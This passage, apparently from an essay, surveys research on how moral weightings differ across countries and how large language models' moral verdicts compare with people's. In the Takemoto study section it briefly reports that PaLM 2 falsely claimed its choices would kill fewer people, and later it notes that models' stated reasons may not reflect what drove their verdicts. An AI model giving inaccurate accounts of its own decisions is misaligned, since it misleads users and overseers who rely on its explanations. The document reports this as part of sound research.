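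The nine factors are not principles either. Someone might spare a child because care means saving years of life, because fairness means giving everyone a chance to grow old, or because children are vulnerable. The experiment can therefore show that two countries treat age differently, but not whether they hold different principles, interpret them differently or weight them differently. It gives clearer evidence about willingness to act, because the team randomly chose which group would die if the car stayed on course and could therefore measure people's preference for inaction separately.

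### Three clusters of countries

To find countries with similar preferences, Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and proceeded as follows:

1. They calculated the nine effects for each country.
2. They standardised each effect, so that a country's score showed how far it was from the average country, relative to how much countries varied.
3. They treated the nine scores as a point in nine-dimensional space, with each country starting as its own cluster.
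4. They repeatedly merged the two clusters whose merger added least to the variation within clusters.

The countries fell into three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. Within it, the Scandinavian countries are close to one another, as are the Commonwealth countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some territories with French ties.

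The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of higher status are both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also shows a weaker preference for humans over pets, and strong preferences for women and for fit people. All three clusters show a moderate preference for people who cross legally and a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. The clusters looked much the same when the team used only answers from people who had not opened the written descriptions, so translation differences probably did not create them.

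The clusters mostly have the same preferences, but in different strengths. People in the Eastern cluster also tend to spare the young, but less often than people in the other clusters. Standardising makes such differences look larger than they are, because it compares each country only with other countries. In the team's chart of 87 countries, the effect of age mostly lies between about 0.4 and 0.6, so people in most of these countries spare the younger group about 70% to 80% of the time.

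The project's public website is easy to misread in a similar way. It rescales the preferences of 117 countries so that the weakest scores 0 and the strongest 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) collects the scores for four of these countries.

| Preference for sparing | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
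| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that its respondents had the weakest preference for saving more people of the 117 countries, not that they were indifferent to the number of victims. A car programmed with that score as a weight would ignore how many people it killed. The gaps between countries may also be modest. For example, if the effect of age ran from 0.40 in the lowest country to 0.60 in the highest, China's score of 0.10 would correspond to an effect of 0.42, and the American score of 0.63 to about 0.53. People in China would then spare the younger group 71% of the time, and Americans 76%.

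How often such differences change the verdict depends on the dilemmas. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country in the Moral Machine data as a voter with 24 weights that picks the outcome with the higher weighted total. In a simpler example with two weights, suppose one country gives the number of lives a weight of 1 and youth a weight of 0.5, while another gives them 1 and 0.25. If we draw each pair of weights as an arrow, and the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, the countries disagree on a share of dilemmas equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees, or about 7%. A country that preferred to spare the old, with weights of 1 and −0.5, would disagree with the first in about 30% of dilemmas.

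Countries whose preferences differ only in strength should agree about most crashes. They will disagree when the factors conflict and nearly balance, which are the cases people argue about. The paper counts a country as approving a policy if the policy matches the country's verdict in more than half of the dilemmas on which the country has a strong opinion. This standard is lenient, because choosing at random would match about half.

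### What goes with a country's preferences

Awad and colleagues also compared the preferences with other facts about each country.

| Countries with | tend to have | Countries compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More individualistic cultures | Stronger preferences for sparing more people and for sparing the young | 87 |
| Stronger rule of law | A stronger preference for sparing those who cross legally | 122 |
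| Higher income per person | A stronger preference for sparing those who cross legally | 110 |
| More economic inequality | A stronger preference for sparing people of higher status | 98 |
| Better health and survival for women relative to men | A stronger preference for sparing women | 104 |
| Greater cultural distance from the United States | Preferences less like American ones | 72 |

The team measured cultural distance with the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs and values. The correlation for cultural distance was 0.49, and the others ranged from 0.29 to 0.50. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how countries rank, so a country's general culture is a rough guide to its verdicts on crashes.

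Some of these links have plausible explanations. Collectivistic cultures emphasise respect for older people, which would weaken the preference for the young. People in countries with weak institutions see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it, which may make them more tolerant of pedestrians who ignore a signal. They could be giving less weight to obeying the law, but they could equally have a different view of what respecting the law requires. Where nearly everyone crosses when the road looks clear, a person may respect the law and still see nothing wrong in crossing.

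The correlations held when the team controlled for several other national characteristics. But neighbouring countries share religions, languages and histories, so 87 countries provide less evidence than 87 independent cases would. A pattern across countries also may not hold among individuals within them. For example, people in unequal countries spare the higher-status character more often, but this does not show that the people who do so are those who most approve of inequality.

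Awad and colleagues found that age, education, gender, income, politics and religion had only small effects on the preferences of the 492,921 respondents who filled in a survey about themselves. None of these characteristics reversed the direction of a preference. For example, both men and women favoured female characters, though women did so more strongly.

### Who chose to answer

The greatest weakness of the Moral Machine experiment is that its participants selected themselves. Most were men, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. (They also had to choose one of the two outcomes, and critics object that forced choices may create preferences that people do not really have.)

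The team checked part of this problem by giving more influence to under-represented groups of Americans, so that the sample matched census data on gender, age, income and education. Every preference kept its direction and its place in the order except the weak one for pedestrians over passengers. This is reassuring about the United States, but reweighting cannot correct for whatever leads some people to take part and others not to. People who have internet access and know one of the website's ten languages may also be less typical of the population in a poor country than in a rich one. Some differences between countries could therefore come from differences in who visited the website.

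Awad and colleagues reply that random noise would not line up with known cultural groups and national statistics. This is a good answer to the charge that the data are worthless, but it is less convincing if the selection of respondents varies with wealth or education, because that could also produce correlations with national statistics.

Representative samples would be the best check, but recruiting them in so many countries would be extremely difficult. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* describes seven studies designed to replicate the experiment, which collected more than 12,000 decisions from people in the United States and Denmark. Both countries belong to the Western cluster, so these studies cannot test the differences between clusters.

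### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode, which showed visitors three versions of the trolley problem. In each, five people will die unless someone intervenes. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country.

| Case | What the intervention involves | Average acceptance |
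| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | Diverting the trolley to a side track, where it kills one person | 81% |
| Loop | Diverting it to a track that loops back towards the five, where one person's body stops it | 72% |
| Footbridge | Pushing a large man off a bridge, so that his body stops it | 51% |

In Switch, the death is a side effect, since the five would still survive if the side track were empty. In Footbridge, the man's death is the means of saving the five, and someone has to push him. In Loop, a man's body also stops the trolley, but nobody has to push him. In all 42 countries, people accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch and least often in Footbridge.

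With small samples, countries can seem to differ by chance, but such differences should shrink as the samples grow. Differences between countries in the gap between Switch and Loop did shrink, and the gap was small and similar in countries with large samples. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among those countries, so culture probably affects how people feel about pushing someone.

Willingness to sacrifice one person varied considerably between countries and was much higher among American respondents than Chinese or Japanese ones. But willingness in the United States was among the highest in the West, and in China and Japan it was among the lowest in the East, so Awad and colleagues warn that comparing only these countries exaggerates the gap between East and West.

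The people in this sample also chose to take part. Of the roughly 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö had earlier used random samples of 1,000 people in the United States, China and Russia, which are better evidence about those countries. They also found that people preferred acting in Switch to acting in Loop. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, quote Ahlenius and Tännsjö's finding that 81% of Americans and 52% of Chinese respondents would act in the side-track case, compared with 39% and 22% on the footbridge. The order of the cases and the gap between the two countries therefore do not depend on who visited a website. The exact percentages do seem to depend on who answers, since average acceptance on the footbridge was 51%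 among the website's mostly young visitors.

The team found that relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones, was a promising predictor of acceptance of the sacrifice. Across 23 countries, it correlated with acceptance at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge, and the correlations held after controlling for individualism, national income and religiosity. Earlier research had found that people put less trust in those who endorse the sacrifice. Losing trust does more harm where friends are hard to replace, so people in those societies have more reason not to endorse it.

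The explanation depends on a distrust that had been shown only in Western societies with high relational mobility. One could also have predicted the opposite, because people who can change friends easily have to compete for them and might guard their reputations more carefully. The correlation was driven largely by the Asian countries, among which it was between 0.83 and 0.95, but the published figures imply that there were only six of them.

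The study shows that countries differ in how often people accept a sacrifice, but not why. As in the dilemmas that Crone and Laham criticised, saving more people always requires action. People in one country could accept the sacrifice less often because they give less weight to numbers, have a stricter principle against killing, or are reluctant to intervene.

An order shared by 42 countries may not be shared by all of humanity. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes research in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, where people had a weaker preference than Canadians for sacrificing one person to save more. Awad and colleagues mention that most people judge accidental wrongs less harshly than deliberate ones, but that people in some small-scale societies do not make this distinction. That looks like a difference in the principle itself, and an online survey is unlikely to reach people in those societies.

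### Personal force and intention

Footbridge differs from Switch in that the sacrifice involves personal force and the death is a means of saving the others. Joshua Greene and colleagues found in the United States that personal force makes a sacrifice less acceptable mainly when the death is a means. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Each participant rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable) in one trolley dilemma and one about a speedboat and people drowning in the sea.

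The team excluded 80.6% of participants from the main analysis under rules it had set in advance, mostly for already knowing such dilemmas or failing attention checks. The table shows how far ratings fell. The "extra drop" is the additional amount by which personal force lowered the rating when the death was a means rather than a side effect.

| | Eastern | Southern | Western |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
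| Drop due to personal force, trolley | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Drop due to personal force, speedboat | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Extra drop when the death is a means, trolley | −0.11 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Same, including people who knew the dilemmas | 0.85 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Extra drop when the death is a means, speedboat | 0.03 | −0.11 | 0.64 |

Personal force lowered the ratings in every cluster and in both dilemmas, which is strong evidence of a widely shared response. Using someone's death as a means also lowered them everywhere. The interaction between the two appeared clearly only in the Western cluster. In the Southern cluster, evidence for the interaction was strong only for the trolley dilemma, and only if the analysis included people who already knew the dilemmas. In the Eastern cluster, the evidence was inconclusive whether or not those people were included, and it became strong for the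 trolley dilemma only when the team dropped all its exclusion criteria.

These results don't establish that people in Eastern countries lack this part of moral psychology. Bago and colleagues had planned for 1,800 participants per cluster in this test, but after exclusions only 323 remained in the Eastern cluster and 690 in the Southern one. More participants in the Eastern cluster also found the dilemmas confusing (19%, compared with 9% in the Western one), and the researchers suggest that the speedboat story, written for Americans, may have been hard to follow elsewhere. People who picture the scene differently may give different verdicts even if they hold the same principles and weight them the same way.

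The team had also expected personal force and intention to matter more in collectivistic cultures, but their planned tests were inconclusive. They also did not find that people in more collectivistic countries thought the sacrifice less acceptable overall. This seems at odds with the Moral Machine's link between individualism and saving more people, but the two results do not strictly conflict, because the Moral Machine measured which group people saved and did not always require action to save the larger one. Still, individualism is a less secure explanation than the website's huge sample might suggest.

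Bago and colleagues changed one feature of the dilemma at a time, so they could test whether people in each cluster respond to a particular consideration, such as whether a death is a means of saving others. This comes closer to identifying a shared principle than counting how many people would push the man, but it doesn't show how people would weigh that principle against fairness or respect for the law.

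### Comparing the foundations themselves

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask people about principles directly. The MFQ-2, the revised questionnaire by Atari and colleagues, is better than the original for comparing cultures because it separates equality from proportionality. Suppose one population averages 4 for equality and 2 for proportionality, and another averages 2 and 4. A questionnaire that combined the two would give both populations 3 for fairness and hide the fact that they understand it in nearly opposite ways.

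Even with a good questionnaire, comparing average ratings between countries can mislead. People in some countries may avoid the ends of a rating scale, and the word for "authority" may suggest a parent in one language and the police in another. If people in one country rate every foundation a point higher, they do not necessarily care more about everything. Comparing care with the other foundations within each country reduces this problem, but the ratings are still not weights.

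*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) collects questionnaire answers and verdicts from the same people. Speakers of six languages judged dilemmas from psychological research and Reddit. They rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each of several principles had been to their decision, then completed the MFQ-2 and a survey of cultural values. Both the values people endorsed and the influences on their decisions, such as emotions and the law, varied between languages.

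This design can show whether people who endorse a principle in general also consider it relevant to a particular case, which a questionnaire alone cannot. But a language such as English is spoken in many cultures, and only three people reviewed each scenario in each language. If the verdicts on a scenario differ between two languages, the difference may be due to the particular people who reviewed it. Their ratings may also be justifications they thought of after deciding, as Haidt would expect.

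### Shared valuations and a bias towards doing nothing

People in different cultures might value lives in much the same way and still differ in how readily they act. The team behind *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* tested this idea by using Americans' valuations to predict the verdicts of British and Chinese students. Their model works as follows:

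1. American students rate how much various people are worth compared with a chimpanzee, which counts as 1,000 points. The ratings of a nun or a soldier form a spread of values instead of a single number.
2. A British or Chinese student learns that one person is about to die, and that saving them would kill someone else.
3. The model draws on the two spreads of values and accumulates evidence, step by step, about which person is worth more.
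4. It predicts a decision when the evidence reaches one of two thresholds, "do something" or "do nothing".

If the starting point is closer to "do nothing", the student needs less evidence to leave things alone than to intervene. The team could detect this bias because the person about to die was sometimes the more valued of the two and sometimes the less valued.

The model's starting point was 10% of the way towards doing nothing for 32 British students choosing between individuals. The model fitted the responses of 58 others, who chose between groups of different sizes, without any bias. For 39 Chinese students who also judged groups, the starting point was 57% of the way towards doing nothing. With this bias, the American valuations explained 93% of the variation in the Chinese students' average choices and response times, compared with only 32% without it.

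Suppose the valuations favour one person strongly enough that an unbiased student would save them 88% of the time. In a simple model of this type, a 57% shift would lower that rate to 59% when saving them requires action and raise it to 97% when no action is needed. Two groups of people could therefore agree about whose life is worth more and still give very different verdicts.

The results support the idea, but only for these kinds of people and these choices. The samples were small groups of students, and the team fitted five other features of the model, including the bias, to the Chinese answers. The people in the dilemmas ranged from terrorists and rapists to nuns and orphans, and most societies would agree about many of those pairs. The students also judged only whose lives to save, so the study cannot show whether they share principles such as fairness or loyalty.

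The team suspect that a bias towards inaction also explains cultural differences in earlier studies, but it cannot easily explain the Moral Machine results. Because the car was equally likely to threaten either group, the bias averages out to some extent. In the example above, 59% and 97% average 78%, so a biased population would seem to have a weaker preference than an unbiased one with the same valuations. A bias should therefore weaken all of a country's preferences together, but China scores higher than Japan for saving more people and lower for saving the young, and the Southern cluster combines a stronger preference for women with a weaker one for humans over pets. Unless these patterns reflect who visited the website, people in those countries must also differ in their principles, their readings or their weights.

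Jiang and Harvey more directly investigated the reluctance to act, with 94 English and 94 Chinese participants. For side-track and footbridge cases, each participant estimated how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice morally acceptable, and then how likely they would be to act themselves. The two groups gave similar estimates of what others would accept, but the Chinese participants rated themselves less likely to act in the side-track cases, though not in the footbridge cases. Replacing the deaths with serious but temporary injuries made no detectable difference in either group.

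Jiang and Harvey suggest that Chinese participants cared more about the people who would disapprove, though they call this speculative. The cultural differences were small, and the Chinese participants were younger on average (27 versus 40) and a larger share were women. The follow-up tests appear to treat each person's four answers as if they came from four people, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

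Reluctance to act may be a matter of principle. Jiang and Harvey mention earlier research in which the most common reason Chinese participants gave for not diverting the trolley was that they had no right to intervene. The model of shared valuations would record this as a bias, although the participants were stating a view about what they were entitled to do. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews the CNI model, which researchers have used to compare Americans with Japanese people. Its dilemmas vary whether acting breaks a moral norm or upholds it, which helps separate concern for consequences, concern for norms and a general preference for inaction. A carmaker would want to know which of these explains a country's verdicts, because people who fear blame for acting may be glad to leave the decision to the car, while those who think nobody has the right to decide who dies may think a programmer has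 no such right either.

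## Whose weightings language models reproduce

When someone describes two crashes and asks which is worse, ChatGPT gives a verdict, although nobody set a weight for care or fairness in it. Language models learn from human text, and their developers then train them towards answers that people prefer. Any weighting that their verdicts imply is a by-product of this training. Because the same model answers people in Denmark, India and Mexico, researchers have tried to find out whose weightings its verdicts resemble.

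### Accident dilemmas

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, rewrote the website's scenes, including the car with failed brakes, as text. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 were each given up to 50,000 of them. Most of the models favoured sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do, but GPT-4 did so more consistently than people. PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving fewer people. When Takemoto asked it for reasons, it often answered falsely that its choice would kill fewer people.

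A year later, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. For each model they calculated the same nine effects (AMCEs) that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people, and then the distance between the two sets:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

where each *m* is one of the model's effects and each *h* is the corresponding human one. The rounded figures for GPT-4 on six of the factors show how this works.

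| Preference for sparing | People | GPT-4 | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| More people | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| People crossing legally | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Women | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Fit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.09 |

The squares add up to 0.61, so the distance is about 0.78. The published distances for the GPT-4 versions range from 0.6 to 0.8, the smallest of any model family. On five of these six factors, GPT-4 has the same preference as people, but more strongly. For example, people spared humans over pets about 80% of the time, and GPT-4 did so at least 95% of the time.

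The distance doesn't show whether a model's preferences are stronger or weaker than people's. A model that always spares humans over pets has an effect of 1.0, and one that does so 60% of the time has an effect of 0.2, so both are 0.4 away from the human effect of 0.6. Deciding every dilemma by coin toss would give nine effects of zero and a distance from the human average of between 1.1 and 1.2, calculated from the rounded figures. The median distance was 0.9 for the commercial models and 1.2 for the open ones, whose developers publish them for anyone to run. Many of the open models were therefore no closer to people than coin tosses would be.

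Takemoto's first study suggests that models are uncompromising because their training rewards confident predictions. Models may also seem uncompromising because the human figures are averages over people who disagree. If 80% of people would spare the human, a model that always gives the majority's answer has an effect of 1.0. So a model with an extreme preference does not reproduce people's disagreement, but it may still favour the same side as most of them.

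This cannot explain the opposite preferences of Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which tended to spare passengers over pedestrians, less fit people over fit ones, and people of lower status over people of higher status. An update can also reverse a preference. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash spared pedestrians about 15% of the time (an effect of −0.7), while the next version spared them about 85% of the time (+0.7). A carmaker that relied on this model would have switched from favoring its passengers to favoring pedestrians without deciding to.

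Among the open models, larger ones tended to be closer to people. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, examined this pattern across 75 configurations of models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude families, nearly all released in 2024 and 2025. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and here it ranged from 0.27 billion to 1 trillion. The distance D fell with size S according to a power law:

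D ∝ S^−0.10

A model with ten times as many parameters is therefore about 21% closer to people (10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79), and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times larger. The fitted distance is about 1.4 at 1 billion parameters, 1.1 at 10 billion, 0.9 at 100 billion and 0.7 at 1 trillion. Typical models therefore do better than the coin only from around 10 billion parameters.

Size accounts for about half of the variation in distance (on a logarithmic scale). Models that reason in writing before they answer were also closer to people, by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9% for one with 100 billion, as estimated from the fit. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size. The sizes of the commercial models are outside estimates, because their makers don't publish them.

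"People" here means visitors to the Moral Machine, who were mostly young, male and from Western countries. A model that moves closer to their average may move further from the average in Japan or Indonesia.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) compared models with people country by country in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. They translated 460 accident dilemmas into 107 languages with Google Translate and tested 19 models: GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o Mini and 16 open ones from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Their distance measure covers only six preferences and compares the percentages of cases in which people and models spare each group, so it runs from 0 to 2.45 and is not comparable with Takemoto's.

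Only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B scored below 0.6. Based on the rounded human figures, random answers would score roughly 0.5, so even these three may be no closer to people than chance. The two 70B models did clearly better than chance in bin Ahmad and Takemoto's test, with distances of about 0.7, so the result also depends on how researchers ask the questions.

GPT-4o Mini's choices differed most from people's, largely because it nearly always chose the same side. The test settings made every model give its most probable answer, which turns a slight preference into the same choice every time. But Llama 3.1 70B gave varied answers under the same settings, so the settings cannot fully explain GPT-4o Mini's uniformity.

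### Moral foundations

Accident dilemmas reveal little about loyalty or sanctity. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six companies 116 scenes from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, including some in which someone only breaks a social norm. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Kirgis compared their ratings with those of the Americans in Scott Clifford's original study.

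The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. In American terms, this is a liberal profile. A general tendency to give high or low ratings can't alone explain it, because the models were harsher on some foundations and more lenient on others.

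Models from the same company tended to resemble one another. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human sample. Kirgis reads this trend from a two-dimensional map of the ratings, with two to six models per company, and calls his results preliminary. He also describes the human sample as nationally representative, although it included nobody over 40.

This result and the power law can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Takemoto's scaling study compares models' forced choices about who dies with those of website visitors from all over the world. Kirgis compares models' ratings of how wrong single acts seem with Americans' ratings. A model could come to save the larger group about as often as people do, but also come to rate an employee's mockery of his own company as less wrong than Americans do.

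The two studies also cover different ranges of model size. Very small models are far from people in accident dilemmas partly because they have hardly any stable preferences, so they get closer as they acquire the preferences that nearly everyone shares. Kirgis tested mostly large commercial models, which had already acquired them. Models of that kind don't get steadily closer to people in accident dilemmas either. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that most of the newer GPT-4o and o1 models were at a distance of 0.9 to 1.0 from people, further than GPT-4.

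Kirgis suspects that the differences between companies come from the later stage of training, in which developers steer a model's answers. He suggests, for example, that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. He cannot test this with his data. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of open Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They found that distinct internal patterns for the foundations form while a model learns from text and that later training changes some of them, so both stages could contribute to the differences.

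### The language of the question

If a model had absorbed each community's values from that community's texts, it should weigh principles as Hindi speakers do when asked in Hindi and as Spanish speakers do when asked in Spanish. Verdicts do change with the language. In the study by Jin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B gave animals more weight in Georgian and Filipino than in most other languages, and it had almost no preference between fit and unfit people in Hungarian and Kazakh.

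Some of this variation may be noise. When the team reworded questions within a language, two Llama models answered at least four of the five versions the same way in only 76% of cases. Translating a question also rewords it, so translation would change some verdicts even if the language itself made no difference.

In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025, revised 2026), Farid, Lin and colleagues examined the reasoning behind models' verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves. They tested 13 open models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of their four datasets was the six-language collection from *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, so they could compare a model's verdicts in each language with those of people who speak it. They scored the match from 0 to 1.

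| Language | Match with local verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models therefore reproduced English speakers' verdicts best, even though each language had a local standard. Some of these standards may be unreliable, because each scenario had only three judges. The Hindi figure suggests a systematic error, not just less knowledge of Hindi speakers' views, because guessing between two answers would normally score about 0.5. Jin and colleagues found no such advantage for widely spoken languages in accident dilemmas. Llama 3.1 70B was closer to people in Chinese (0.38) and Luxembourgish (0.37) than in English (0.58).

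The reasoning varied less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B classify the explanations that Qwen3.5-27B wrote. Arguments from consequences were the most common in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty came first. One expert checked 40 of these classifications, in English and Hindi, and mostly agreed.

The models' verdicts also did not follow local values closely. On the translated datasets, in four of the six languages, words associated with care predicted whether a model would permit an act. But on the dataset with local verdicts, the importance local people gave to care did not reliably predict the models' decisions in any language. A model that answers in Arabic is therefore not a good stand-in for Arabic speakers, even if its verdict differs from its verdict in English.

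These studies change the language of the question and the language of the reasoning together. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated them in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* by giving models dilemmas in English or Chinese and telling them to reason in either language, which makes four combinations. An example with invented numbers shows the share of dilemmas in which a model blames the person telling the story.

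| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dilemma in English | 42% | 35% |
| Dilemma in Chinese | 39% | 31% |

Changing the language of reasoning shifts the percentage by 7 points in the first row and 8 in the second, or 7.5 on average. Changing the language of the dilemma shifts it by 3 points in one column and 4 in the other, or 3.5 on average. An ordinary comparison would use only the 42% and the 31%, so it could not separate these two contributions to the 11-point gap.

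The real averages were 7.2 points for the language of reasoning and 3.5 for the language of the dilemma. Nine models completed all four combinations of the two: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-235B, Ernie 4.5, GLM-4.6, Grok 4, Magistral Medium, Nemotron Nano and GPT-OSS-20B. The dilemmas were 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 cases adapted from a Chinese dataset.

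In one of the dilemmas, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. The same model's verdict was against the parents in English and in their favor in Chinese. The English reasoning gave priority to equality and the Chinese reasoning to loyalty, which suggests a change in how the values were weighted more than a misunderstanding of the story. But Li and colleagues point out that they controlled only the language of the written reasoning and could not observe the model's internal calculations.

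A user may not know which language a model reasons in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when instructed to, so Chinese users of such a model might get verdicts closer to its English ones. Nearly all of the 13 models in the wider comparison were more lenient than people. When the question and the reasoning were in the same language, the models blamed the storyteller in 40% of the Reddit dilemmas and 30% of the Chinese ones, compared with 54% for Reddit users and 50% for Chinese annotators.

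### Whether institutions leave a trace in language

A language might affect verdicts because of the conditions its speakers live in. Evading tax looks different where taxes pay for schools than where officials steal the money. If people's writing reflects this difference, a model could learn to give "obey the law" less weight in some languages than in others. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested this idea in nine languages, from Danish, whose speakers live with little corruption, to Bengali, whose speakers live with much more. Six leading models, including one from DeepSeek, rated the acceptability of various acts on a scale from 1 to 5.

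In the first study, the questions named the institution explicitly, for example by asking about an informal payment to an official for a permit. Ratings of these questions differed no more between languages than ratings of questions about private matters, such as deceiving a friend. The second study added scenes in which an institution mattered but the text did not say so. Ratings of these ambiguous scenes differed more between languages than ratings of private matters (p = 0.007), but ratings of the explicit scenes did not (p = 0.14). Powdthavee suggests that words such as "official" and "payment" trigger a standard response that developers have trained into the models, which hides what the models learned from each language.

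The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the two results suggest. The explanation requires the ambiguous scenes to produce more disagreement than the explicit ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), and he had chosen this comparison in advance as the main test. Ratings also did not reliably differ more between languages whose speakers live under less similar institutions. A link appeared only when he left out Chinese, a decision he made after seeing the data. The differences between languages were also small. Even for the ambiguous scene that divided them most, the standard deviation across languages was only 0.34 points on the five-point scale.

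The idea is still worth testing further, because it would explain some differences between languages by how a model interprets a principle in each one. A model might give the law the same weight in Danish and Hindi but assume in Hindi that the law often fails to achieve its purpose.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Even when a model's verdicts match people's, it may support them with different principles. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short English scenarios and, for most of the scenarios, pick their reasons from a list of principles. The list comes from a modern version of Ross's duties and includes harm, promise-keeping, truthfulness, gratitude and respect. The team tested three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, and four smaller open models based on Google's Gemma.

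The three leading models agreed with the majority of the human judges on 88% to 89% of the scenarios. Pairs of human judges agreed with each other 88% of the time, so the models would be hard to tell from another person by their verdicts alone.

Their reasons differed more. In one scenario, someone is asked, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and answers, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three human judges called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether one owes the toll. All the models called it morally wrong. This was typical of the scenarios about excuses, in which people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%) and the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). The principle people cited most often in these scenarios was promise-keeping, which the models cited much less, more often citing harm, respect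 and justice.

People also disagreed with one another about reasons. For questions that allowed several principles, the team measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both judges picked by the number that at least one of them picked. If one judge picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is 1/3. For questions with a single answer, the figures are how often two judges gave the same answer.

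| | Between people | Between people and models | Between the leading models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What is wrong with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Reason in justice cases | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

A model's reasons thus differed from a person's only slightly more than two people's reasons differed from each other. A larger difference is that the leading models resembled one another much more than people did, at least in their choice of principles. If millions of people take moral advice from a few such models, they may hear a narrower range of reasons than they would from one another, even if most people accept each verdict.

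The systematic shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is better evidence than the low overlap that the models and humans judge on different grounds, because random disagreement would not all go in one direction. But the human standard came from only five people, all with a broadly Central European background. The reasons the models give also need not be what produced their verdicts, as PaLM 2's false claims about the number of deaths illustrate. Machidon and colleagues raise the same concern.

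All three companies have released newer models since, and earlier updates moved verdicts both closer to people's and further from them. In any version, a difference between the model's grounds and people's would matter most in cases unlike those in the test. If a model treats breaking a promise mainly as a form of disrespect, it will agree with most people about a friend who rudely fails to turn up, but when someone breaks an important promise with a polite apology, it may judge that only slightly wrong.

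## Whether a machine should act on the public's weightings

Even a machine that reproduced people's weightings perfectly, and for the same reasons, might be wrong to act on them. Weightings are facts about what people think, and no survey can show that a car ought to follow them. Some people respond that since cultures weigh principles differently, no weighting is correct, and a car may as well follow the local one.

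### What follows from disagreement

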